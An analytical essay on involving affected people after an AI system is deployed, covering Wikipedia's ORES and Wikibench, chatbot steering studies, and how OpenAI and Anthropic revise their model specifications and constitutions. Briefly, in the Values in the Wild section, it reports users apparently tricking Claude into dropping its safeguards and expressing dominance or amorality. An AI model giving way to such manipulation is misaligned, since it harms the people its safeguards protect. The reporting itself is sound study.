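Post-deployment participation means involving affected people in judging or changing a system that is already in use. A council's claimants would know more about what it is like to face four checks in a year than reviewers with full access to its records. Few projects that researchers call participatory reach this stage. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 papers on such projects and interviewed 12 of their authors. Only 18 projects engaged the same people more than once, and only three involved community members from start to finish. Eight let participants help decide the system's purpose, and none let them decide against using AI.

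A research project usually ends with a paper, so these counts may understate involvement in organisations that run a system for years. But interviewees from companies and public agencies described similar limits. Their superiors' mandates and deadlines largely determined who could take part and what was open to discussion.

### The snapshot problem

Some teams train a model to represent each participant so that people don't have to keep coming back. Each participant compares pairs of possible outcomes, the team fits a model to the answers, and the model votes on the participant's behalf whenever a decision comes up. Delgado and colleagues object that such a model captures only what the participant valued at one time.

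*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which a model was to vote on a participant's behalf for an unspecified time, even if the participant's preferences changed. Suppose such a model votes for someone who is helping to decide where a charity sends its donations, and who at first gives nearness a weight of 0.7 and need a weight of 0.3. One site scores 9 for nearness and 3 for need, and another scores 4 and 9. The model votes for the nearer site, by 7.2 to 5.5. A year later the participant cares more about need and would reverse the weights, which favours the other site by 7.5 to 4.8, but the model still votes for the nearer one.

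People's preferences can change while a team is recording them. One interviewee had built a system for allocating resources, and many participants finished the exercise with very different priorities from those they started with. They might think only about their own access to nearby resources at first, then wonder whether poverty and income should count too as they compared pairs of outcomes. This change is arguably a benefit of taking part, but a model trained on all the answers mixes earlier views with later ones.

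The obvious remedy is to ask people again, but this becomes difficult when there are many of them. Another interviewee was designing a matching system for a platform with hundreds of thousands of members, only a few hundred of whom were available at any moment. The best way to match them changed depending on who was available. The team settled for simulations based on simplified preferences.

A less demanding option would be to give each model an expiry date and ask the person it represents to repeat a few of the old comparisons before then. If their answers have changed, the model should stop voting until the team has retrained it. But if the person never replies, the organisation has to decide whether to keep using their old opinion or leave it out.

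### Forms of participation after launch

People can also stay involved directly, in several ways that suit different problems:

| Form | Who takes part | What they hand over | Who has to respond | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and appeals | Users, and people subject to a decision | Reports of errors; objections | Staff who can correct the decision or the system | Staff fix single cases and miss the pattern, or take silence for approval |
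| Recurring panels | A small group that meets regularly | Advice and draft rules | The organisation that convened the panel | The host controls the agenda; members grow unlike the people they speak for |
| Community audits and test data | People who know the setting | Evidence of errors; labelled examples | Developers who choose or retrain the model | Developers prefer their own tests |
| Steering during use | The person using the system | Corrections, settings, refusals | The software at once; the developer only if corrections reach them | The work falls on the user, and the correction helps nobody else |
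| Tools built by outsiders | Affected people and their allies | Reviews, shared evidence and labour | Nobody has a duty to | Volunteers tire, or the owner changes the system |

A feedback channel works best when a fault is obvious and many people see it. For example, engineers were moving ORES, a service that scores edits to Wikipedia, to a new platform when a user reported that the Finnish edition was labelling practically every new edit "very likely bad faith". The user posted the report on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers and volunteers track bugs, and noted that the trouble began around the time of the move, so the engineers knew where to look. A similar report in February 2026 concerned filters that had stopped working, and Phabricator lists that fault as resolved.

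If a model is slightly biased against beginners, it may never prompt such a report. Each beginner sees a single edit disappear and cannot know that it is happening to others. The pattern is visible only if someone counts the complaints, as the council did with its repeated checks.

Panels can consider questions that no single complaint raises. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, a 2024 paper on writing rules for language models, draws on one of the more intensive examples. It reports on 15 weeks of meetings in which an AI company met nine experts in a particular field twice a week to work on how its model should behave. Each meeting lasted 60 to 90 minutes, so an expert who attended them all would have spent 30 to 45 hours there, long enough to learn how a model behaves and to change their advice. But these were specialists, and the company and its research partners led the activities. A standing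 body such as Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advises the city on welfare, can bring the first-hand experience of affected people.

After a few years, members of any panel know the staff, the jargon and why things are difficult. This makes them better at the work but less like the people they are supposed to represent. Replacing a third of the members each year would keep some experience on the panel while bringing in people who still find the system strange.

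### What Wikipedia's community wanted from ORES

ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, went online in July 2015. Its models estimate whether an edit damages an article and whether the editor meant well. Editors use ORES indirectly, through tools for patrolling recent changes. Volunteer developers and teams at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, build its scores into those tools.

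Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, studied the service when it had been running for several years and supported 42 language editions. They used value-sensitive algorithm design, the method that Zhu and colleagues had tried on Wikipedia two years earlier. They interviewed 16 people by phone or video: five who had helped build ORES or worked for the Foundation, two outside researchers, two volunteer developers and seven editors. From the transcripts they derived five values that people in all these groups shared. ORES and the tools built on it should:

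- reduce the effort of maintaining the encyclopedia;
- leave final decisions to human judgement;
- support people who work in different ways;
- encourage good relations with newcomers and other under-represented editors;
- help to establish which people and algorithms the community can trust.

The researchers had expected different groups to emphasise different values and were surprised to find no obvious conflict between them. The difficulty was serving all five values together. Fast tools save patrollers work, but a well-meaning beginner may not return if their first contribution is removed within seconds. One volunteer developer suggested leaving such edits up for a while, since a formatting error that readers see for an hour, or even a day, does little harm.

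Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, had already made one such choice by excluding data about the warnings an editor had received, because he did not want the models to use people's "rap sheets". He estimated that this almost doubled the number of edits patrollers had to review. The models still used editors' registration status and experience, so they could learn to rate edits as more suspect because newcomers made them.

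Halfaker also wanted anyone to be able to experiment with ORES. On Spanish Wikipedia, a developer built Patrobot, which instantly undid every edit that ORES scored as more likely than not to be vandalism. The developer had misunderstood the scores. At that threshold, only 25% of the edits the model flagged were damaging. Patrobot ran for weeks, and the community had no way to turn it off.

The researchers could identify values from sixteen interviews, but not how widely people hold them. They posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum, where editors agreed with the five values and called human authority absolutely critical. Halfaker was both an author and an interviewee, although his colleagues kept him out of the analysis and the writing of the results. A more serious weakness is that the study identifies only one of the seven editors as a newcomer, even though the models are most likely to misjudge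 newcomers.

### What became of ORES

The study ended with 25 recommendations. For example, people should be able to tell when an algorithm has undone their work and to contest it, and the community should be able to choose how confident a model must be before it flags an edit. In 2023 the Foundation's engineers moved the models to a new platform called Lift Wing. Wikimedia announced that from 25 September a compatibility layer would handle requests from tools that still relied on ORES. The engineers also stopped developing the models for damage and good faith and focused on Revert Risk, which predicts whether someone will undo an edit.

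Halfaker asked on a Wikimedia mailing list whether he had missed a community discussion about this. He argued that people undo edits for many reasons, and that patrollers need to tell deliberate damage from honest mistakes. Luca Toscano, an engineer, replied that the old models were still available, but that nobody had asked about them in almost two years. Most had never been retrained, and a small team could not keep hundreds of models up to date. The compatibility layer left out a function for finding suitable thresholds because there was no sign in the logs that people relied on it. Albon (2023), writing for the same team, also argued from fairness. After years of work, the models built for individual wikis covered only about 33 of 330 wikis, whereas one model that worked in any language could serve them all.

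Albon's argument is strong, because close involvement had produced good tools for a tenth of the communities and nothing for the rest. Toscano's evidence is weaker, because people who rely on a filter may not know which model it uses or that the model is about to change. Even Halfaker wrote that he was only then realising how much would become unavailable.

There is no sign that the 2020 findings influenced these decisions. When engineers added Revert Risk to the filters for recent changes, they chose a single threshold of 0.95 for every wiki because separate thresholds could be hard to maintain, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*. They later set the threshold for some larger wikis to keep false positives below 15%, according to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator. This is a sensible precaution, but it was the engineers who chose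 the 15% limit.

The new filters were meant to complement the old ones, and a plan on Wikimedia Phabricator would extend them to wikis that never had models for damage and good faith. The plan's measure of success is whether moderators patrol more edits. This fits the first of the five values, but it would not show whether more newcomers were giving up.

### Test data made by the community

Wikipedia's volunteers supplied training data for ORES through a website called Wikilabels. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wikibench*, asked eight of them what was wrong with it. On Wikilabels, one person judged each edit alone. Volunteers also had to leave Wikipedia's site and repeat work they already did as patrollers. Participants thought this was a key reason Wikilabels' use had not lasted.

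Wikibench, the tool that Kuo and colleagues built in response, adds a small form to the page where patrollers already compare two versions of an article. A patroller marks the edit as damaging or not and as made in good or bad faith, and can indicate low confidence. The first answer becomes the edit's "primary" label, which is supposed to express the group's view. Anybody can change it, and the software invites people who disagree to discuss the case instead of settling it by vote, because Wikipedia's norms favour discussion over polling. All individual labels stay visible, so developers can distinguish clear cases from those on which people firmly disagree.

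Twelve Wikipedians used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. To check the results, the researchers had five other Wikipedians judge 33 edits on which Wikibench and Wikilabels disagreed. The group's conclusions matched the Wikibench labels more often than the Wikilabels ones.

The researchers then used the new data to test how well the two generations of models, ORES and Revert Risk, separated damaging edits from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert Risk scored 0.79. The Foundation's developers had reported that Revert Risk did better, because they tested the models against records of which edits people had undone, and people sometimes undo good edits. In one case, an editor removed some vandalism and the vandal kept putting it back. Revert Risk flagged the removal as suspect, and correctly predicted that somebody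 would undo it.

ORES had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from volunteers' answers to the same kind of question. Halfaker also co-wrote the study. But both tests may be accurate, and choosing between them means deciding what the model is for. The developers' test measures how well a model predicts what editors do, while the community's test measures how well it agrees with what community members think editors should do. Halfaker had told the engineers about similar preliminary results in the mailing-list discussion, and they kept to their plan.

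Because patrollers label edits as they come in, this kind of data could stay current and avoid the snapshot problem, provided enough people keep labeling. Of the edits added while all 12 participants were active, 79% received labels from at least two people. Including edits added after participants began to finish the study lowers the share to 57%. A week is also too short to show whether volunteers would continue for a year without payment, although some participants declined the $150 offered.

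*MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a browser extension that communities can use to report on their own chatbot conversations. Each community can configure the report fields and host the software itself. A group of translators, for instance, could test a chatbot on the texts they translate and use their own definition of success. The chatbot's developer could still ignore the results.

### Steering a chatbot during use

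Someone using a chatbot can object at the moment it goes wrong. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied how people would like to do this. They recruited 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities for workshops, some new to language models and some expert. Two weeks beforehand, the participants received "misalignment diaries" to record what they had asked for, how the answer fell short, what they tried next and whether it worked.

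In four workshops of about three hours each, small groups discussed why these episodes had mattered and which values were at risk. They then picked images that suggested how they would like to respond, and sketched controls that would let them do so. One participant compared the work to herding goats, because a few answers always go astray and it is useful to know in advance which conditions cause this.

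Many diary entries described ordinary failures, such as invented sources and broken code that ChatGPT called "bulletproof". Others involved values more directly. A broad request for publications on movements against slavery produced mostly American material. A researcher planning a study with vulnerable people was advised that the study would not reflect lived experience if it left out people in the middle of a mental health crisis.

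Participants usually responded by rewording the request. When they could design freely, they sketched a world map of the places an answer drew on, with a compass to redirect the answer, sliders for trading off values, and a daily limit on use. Some sketches were vague about how the controls would work, and the map depends on the model accurately reporting where its answer comes from. Several groups also considered it legitimate to stop using the model, especially where it conflicted with their duty of care to others.

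The participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, and nobody built the controls, so the study is a source of ideas rather than evidence that they work. The controls would probably be more useful to people with technical experience, who were readier to experiment, than to people like the participant who had no interest in learning tricks for writing prompts. Steering also lets only users influence the system, so the vulnerable people in the planned study, who were indirect stakeholders, depended on a researcher to notice that the advice was bad and reject it.

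An employer or developer could learn more from the diaries than from the sketches. A correction made in a chat normally helps one person once, but if 50 employees kept diaries for two weeks each year, their organisation could find out which failures recurred and report them to the supplier.

### Acting without the owner's consent

All these forms of involvement depend on the system's owner listening to people, or at least giving them controls. Turkopticon, a tool that shows workers' reviews of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, did not need Amazon's cooperation. Pozzi and Tacq emphasise that it let workers contribute knowledge as well as receive it. Its designers involved workers in the design and, once the tool attracted public attention, asked them what they thought of how people were talking about it.

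Turkopticon works because its users have a choice. A worker who reads a bad review can skip the task, and a client who treats people badly may then find it harder to get work done. A benefit claimant cannot pick a different council, and a patient often cannot pick a different hospital. For them, a similar tool could collect evidence and put people in touch with one another, but it would put little direct pressure on the system's owner. Someone would also have to moderate the reviews and repair any add-on that breaks when the owner redesigns the website.

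People without formal influence can also refuse to cooperate. Moderators made more than 8,000 Reddit forums private, which *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes as a protest against Reddit's data dealings with AI firms. Opposition may achieve most before a system is in place. Smith and colleagues recount how public bodies in St. Paul, Minnesota, agreed without consulting residents to share students' data to predict which children were at risk of delinquency. Residents' protests ended the agreement.

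### Who drops out, and who talks to no effect

People who stay involved are rarely typical of those who started. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that many Wikipedia newcomers left after automated tools rudely undid their first edits. A later survey of the remaining editors would have missed the people worst affected by the tools.

A panel of affected people can appear to grow more satisfied with a system because dissatisfied members leave. Suppose a panel starts with 20 members who are satisfied and 20 who are not. If 10% of the satisfied members and 40% of the dissatisfied ones leave each year, about 16 and 7 will remain after two years. The share of satisfied members will have risen from 50% to about 70% without anyone changing their mind. An organisation should therefore report how many people have left and ask them why.

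Some participants leave because they are tired. Taking part competes with work and family, and one researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that full participation would leave people without "a life to live". The Wikibench and chatbot studies were too short to measure this fatigue, but judging from Wikilabels, one cause may be asking people to do the same work twice. Organisations can ask for less by collecting judgements that people already make during their day, as Wikibench does, and by meeting only when there is something to decide.

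Others stop participating because nothing changes as a result. Ajmani and colleagues, who interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs. People first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a free choice, and finally agency, the ability to shape the outcome. A yearly survey with a clear consent form can provide the first two indefinitely without giving people agency.

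Practitioners often defend limited consultation as better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of somebody's time, which was still an improvement. Delgado and colleagues reply that limited consultation can be worse than none if it takes people's effort without giving anything back, reinforces existing power inequalities, or prevents more meaningful participation. This objection seems right when an organisation cites the consultation as proof of support. But two hours spent honestly on one open question, such as the wording of a refusal letter, can be worthwhile. The organisation should tell people beforehand what they can change and report the resulting changes afterwards.

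### What continued involvement has changed

Advocates of participation can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that most of these failures occurred where people could speak but had no power to decide. They can therefore treat disappointing consultations as a reason to give participants more control. Delgado and colleagues distinguish four degrees of control: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the process. They ask project leaders to choose openly among these. Many advocates add that people have a right to a say in what affects them, whether or not the product improves. A lack of measured benefits does not refute that argument, but the argument doesn't establish which form of participation an organisation should choose.

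There is some evidence that involving volunteers has practical effects. Wikimedia Phabricator's *status update june 3rd 2017* (2017) reports that volunteers' labels enabled the ORES team to build new models for the French and Finnish editions, which were in use by June 2017. The same update describes another team adjusting its filter thresholds, but the engineers' own analysis prompted that change. It had shown that patrollers could use the damage and good-faith models together to find well-meaning newcomers in difficulty.

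The volunteers who labelled edits changed a working system, but by supplying what its engineers had asked for. When Halfaker questioned the engineers' aims in 2023, he had expertise, early data and a public forum, but still did not change their course. Turkopticon helped workers but did not change Mechanical Turk's rules. None of these cases includes a comparison with a similar system whose users were not involved, so they cannot show how much involving users helped or hurt.

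## Revising the values of general-purpose AI models

ORES served one purpose on one family of websites, and its engineers and volunteers could argue about it on the same mailing list. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude may help with homework, contracts and repair requests within the same minute. Its developer trains it, and other organisations then build it into their own products. Value-sensitive design starts from people in a setting, but a general-purpose model is used in thousands of settings, most of which its developer never sees.

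### One model, many settings

Suppose the housing association adds a chatbot for tenants, built on a model it rents from OpenAI. The association knows its tenants, but only OpenAI can retrain the model, and it knows nothing about the tenants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, acknowledges that a model running inside another company's software cannot detect whether there is an end user apart from the software's developer. Without knowing whether there are users, OpenAI's team cannot list the stakeholders.

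OpenAI's answer is to rank instructions by who gives them. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. For the association's chatbot, the ranking would work roughly like this:

| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI; nobody can override it | Give no help with building weapons |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it by product or type of user | Take extra care with teenagers |
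| Developer | The housing association | Discuss only repairs |
| User | The tenant | Answer in Polish |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing |

This ranking, unlike a value hierarchy, determines whose instructions take priority, and it places the tenant below the association. The neighbour downstairs, whose ceiling could collapse if the chatbot misjudges a leak, gives no instructions and so has no level in the ranking. OpenAI's rules against causing harm protect indirect stakeholders like this neighbour, but only from problems OpenAI has foreseen.

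OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. This is reasonable for a note-taking app, but less so for a landlord's chatbot, because tenants are unlikely to move house if it refuses to discuss damp.

### Constitutions and specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are value specifications on an unusually large scale. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the document mainly for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can tell whether a surprising answer is a bug or intended. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. The text usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects its models to achieve within about three months, and a set of test scenarios shows where they fall short.

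Most revisions start from public feedback, problems found during development, changes in safety policy, or new products and capabilities. These resemble the triggers a council might use for its benefit model, except that OpenAI lists no fixed review date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. In October 2025, for example, the company added a section telling models to support people's connections to the wider world and to avoid language that could make someone isolated or emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Friendship was already valued, but it became relevant to chatbot design once people began to treat chatbots as companions. This is one of the types of value change that Van Der Weij and colleagues describe.

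Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is written primarily for Claude. It is the final authority on how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, though some specialised models do not fully fit it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document to generate training data and rank candidate answers. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), who wrote the constitution, credit several Claude models as co-authors and thank external reviewers for feedback.

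Anthropic's constitution for Claude replaced a list of instructions from 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic had found that Claude struggled to apply those instructions to situations they did not mention. The new text therefore explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants and keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. It argues that even a more intelligent model cannot work out which trade-offs people want, and that telling a model only to be "helpful and safe" would leave people no rules to debate.

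Each approach has a drawback when values need revising. Reviewers can see exactly what to change in a rule, but it may not cover the next new product. Reasons apply to more cases, but reviewers can disagree about whether an answer was wise. Revising either document does not change existing models until the company trains or instructs them differently, and both companies say their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

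Publishing the constitution lets outsiders see what Anthropic intends, but they can object to a passage only if they can find it. In a critique quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic considers the text inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to them.

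### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. It then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey paper, reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the majority's principles would govern the model even when the people using it had voted against them.

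Anthropic's experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, had little effect on the company's products. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic adopted only one principle chosen by the public in later models, although it had acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own.

OpenAI went further in 2025 by connecting a survey to a document already in force, its Model Spec. For the survey, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw five to 20 invented requests on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

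OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is difficult to interpret because, as OpenAI points out, the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people without much help from the Model Spec.

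The company tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a researcher could not read every response to a much larger survey.

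The proposals then went through internal review. OpenAI's post discusses changes it adopted, deferred or set aside, and a software vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), gives details of three:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | The old wording left room for interpretation |
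| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and safeguards first |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three outcomes. OpenAI's notes on the September 2025 update also credit the exercise with clearer language about when models should keep a developer's instructions confidential and with several other improvements.

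The adopted change about politics clarified an existing rule, while the refused one would have altered what the rule allows. OpenAI had warned that public input would count for less the higher it ranked a rule. It had a good argument for refusing, because participants judged single answers and were not prompted to think about a million personalised political messages. But this resulted from OpenAI's survey design. A workshop could have explained the risk to participants and asked whether they still wanted the change.

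### Later rounds in 2026

OpenAI returned to the same data in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 requests. Participants scored each criterion from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

The researchers released a full version and a shorter one, which keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. The short version includes neither. It is easier to use, but readers can't tell from it that participants disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

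They also turned the full version into a score. Each criterion that an answer satisfies adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 5 from 16 people adds 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that only its author saw and rated 10 also adds 10 points. This gives a single participant a good deal of influence, which can draw attention to a neglected concern but can also give too much weight to an eccentric one.

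To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. The answer with the higher score won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ordering about 75% of the time. They therefore predict this group's average preferences fairly well but any one person's preferences poorly.

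CoVal did not propose changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment, but it does not credit another round of public input in its notes on the three updates after September 2025. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them, and lists frequent shifts in public opinion among the difficulties. Such shifts are a reason to repeat a survey, because a single round cannot detect them.

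Repeating surveys takes up people's time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI agents could take over some of the work. In their experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three procedures. In the first, they argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and argued on their behalf. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

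Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they preferred having an agent to the single model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. An agent that interviews its person again for each topic also partly avoids the snapshot problem.

However, the agents did not represent everyone equally well. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the result if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of four rival models. People who could afford a better model, or knew how to instruct it, would have more say.

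Another result matters more for constitutions, which are written in prose. When Anthis and colleagues first had agents draft policies in prose, the discussions in 1,000 trials ended at the earliest possible moment because the agents already agreed, so the team switched to budgets to produce real disagreement. Agents revising a constitution might likewise approve agreeable wording that hides a conflict. Also, each of the 746 participants was the only human in the discussion, so the experiment cannot show how people would feel about losing to one another.

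### Watching the model at work

Developers can also look at what their models do. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, is the largest attempt to observe a model's realized values. The researchers took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, and removed the purely factual ones, which left about 308,000. A Claude model then identified and grouped the values that Claude expressed in these conversations, such as safety in advice about a baby.

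The researchers identified 3,307 distinct values in five broad groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Most were values Anthropic would have hoped for, including professionalism, clarity and transparency. A few, such as dominance and amorality, were the opposite of what it intended, and the researchers suspected that users had tricked the model into dropping its safeguards. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of the conversations, reframed them in about 7% and strongly resisted them in 3%.

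A team could never have collected such a list in workshops. The list also shows that values depend on the setting, since Claude emphasised healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships and accuracy when they asked about history. A developer could repeat the analysis for each new model to see whether any values have become less common or new ones have appeared.

The method has several limitations. Claude did the labelling, so it may have missed problems it shares with the model it was judging, or labelled as helpful what a person would call flattery. The sample came from Anthropic's app, so it excludes products like the association's chatbot. The researchers could see which values Claude expressed, but not whether its advice served those values after the conversation ended. The conversations came only from users, so if someone asked Claude how to dismiss a colleague, the colleague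 would appear in the data only as a topic.

Anthropic still uses this kind of analysis. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. These counts don't measure how much such requests matter. Although the requests seem rare, a model that leaned slightly towards one candidate could still do harm in a close election.

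Companies can survey large numbers of people directly. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. This finding is useful for understanding people's hopes, but turning it into a sentence in a constitution would take much more work, and the people asked were again users.

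### Taking part closer to the use

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model that is supposed to work for everyone everywhere, because participants have to discuss principles so general that they can neither foresee the harms nor check the results. The paper divides the work into three layers. The foundation is the model itself, and the surface is a particular application, such as one hospital's tool for summarising patients' notes. Between them is a proposed "subfloor", where people from one domain develop shared data, norms and governance for many applications. The paper's example domains are clinical care, financial services and journalism.

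In housing, 40 associations and their tenants' groups could build a subfloor together. They might agree on a few hundred test conversations about leaks, damp and rent arrears, a rule that chatbots must refer dangerous problems to a person, and contract terms requiring the supplier to give notice before changing the model. Each association would still consult its own tenants about its own chatbot, but it would not have to start from nothing, and the tenants would have something specific to discuss.

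The proposal fits VSD well because it restores the setting that the method needs and puts participation where people can see its effects. But the subfloor depends on a model that somebody else controls. If a new version of the model gives worse answers in Polish, the associations will see this in the test conversations, but they can then only complain, work around the fault or find another supplier. A joint complaint from forty associations would at least be harder to ignore than a complaint from one. The subfloor also does little for people who open a chatbot at home and ask about anything, since they belong to no domain, so the developer's defaults still matter most for them.

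### Who writes the instructions

An organisation that deploys a model usually expresses its values in a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, point out that anyone who controls this prompt can change a system's values by editing a few lines, without retraining it. In July 2025 xAI revised the prompt of its chatbot Grok repeatedly within a week. The company deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, added a similar one three days later, and three days after that told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. That month Grok also produced racist messages, which xAI blamed on unauthorised changes to the prompt.

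Such fast revision is useful in an emergency, but most users never see the prompt and cannot tell that it has changed. Neumann and colleagues analysed what published and leaked prompts cover, then surveyed 109 users about them. Respondents prioritised privacy and freedom from bias. They overwhelmingly wanted to know what the prompts contained, and they wanted more control over some parts of a system's behaviour than others.

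The survey was small, and people can easily favour transparency in a questionnaire. The cookie project found that people soon stop reading what a browser keeps showing them. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some things secret, because published safeguards are easier to evade. Neither objection applies strongly to the housing association, because its prompt would mostly be about boilers. It could publish the prompt with a dated list of changes, and ask its tenants' panel about any change that affects who the chatbot will help.

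AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, move more of these decisions to the user. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read files, run programs and use accounts. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026. They then used a language model to pick out 73,093 first-person accounts and label each with the value at stake, the part of the agent it concerned and whether the user's experience had met that value.

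The researchers started with Friedman and colleagues' list of 13 values, left out courtesy, and added nine that they found in the posts, including affordability and meaningful human control. The additions support the critics who doubted that a ready-made list would be enough. Values came up disproportionately often around the conditions people set for the agent's work, such as what it could spend, which files it could reach and when it had to ask permission. Users' experiences of how the agent accounted for its use of resources met their values only 35% of the time, the lowest rate for any part of the system, and a developer would not fix that by revising only the model's constitution.

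Some of the other contrasts are less informative than they look. People posting about exposure to risk reported a value as met in only 11% of cases, but people who write about a risk are nearly always describing something that went wrong. Reddit users who install an experimental agent are also an unusual group. Six people checked the labels on 400 posts, but they could see the model's answers when checking, and the team had used the same posts to develop its categories. The study is better evidence about which subjects to investigate than about how often agents fail their users.

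### Whether this is stakeholder involvement

Surveys and usage analysis can reasonably be counted as stakeholder involvement under VSD. The method's founders surveyed the people crossing the plaza without giving them a vote on the screens. They also did not expect designers to support whatever people want, so OpenAI could refuse a popular proposal and still be practising VSD. A survey in 19 countries also includes far more kinds of people than a workshop with three participants.

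The argument against this is that the investigations are supposed to correct one another, and people can correct a researcher only if they can challenge the researcher's assumptions. At the workshop on the lung-disease app, participants replaced pain with breathlessness because the researchers had chosen the wrong symptom. OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria, but the company chose the requests, interpreted the answers and, as it admits, never checked its final proposals with them. People whose conversations are included in a usage analysis have even less opportunity to correct the researchers, since nobody asks them anything. Indirect stakeholders hardly appear in either kind of research.

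Usage analysis provides evidence about stakeholders and is a good way to find out which values a model realizes, but including people's data in a study does not by itself involve them. A survey can involve respondents in a limited way if the company goes back to them with its conclusions. OpenAI persuaded 685 of its original participants to return for the CoVal study, where they ranked more answers. It could also have shown them the new wording on political content and asked whether that was what they had meant.

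## Who decides when values conflict

OpenAI surveyed people about how its models should answer, but its own staff decided which of the respondents' preferences to adopt. Every project that studies stakeholders' values needs someone to make such decisions, because people's values conflict and describing a conflict does not resolve it. The founders of value-sensitive design do not think that people's preferences settle these conflicts, but they say little about what does or who should make the final decision.

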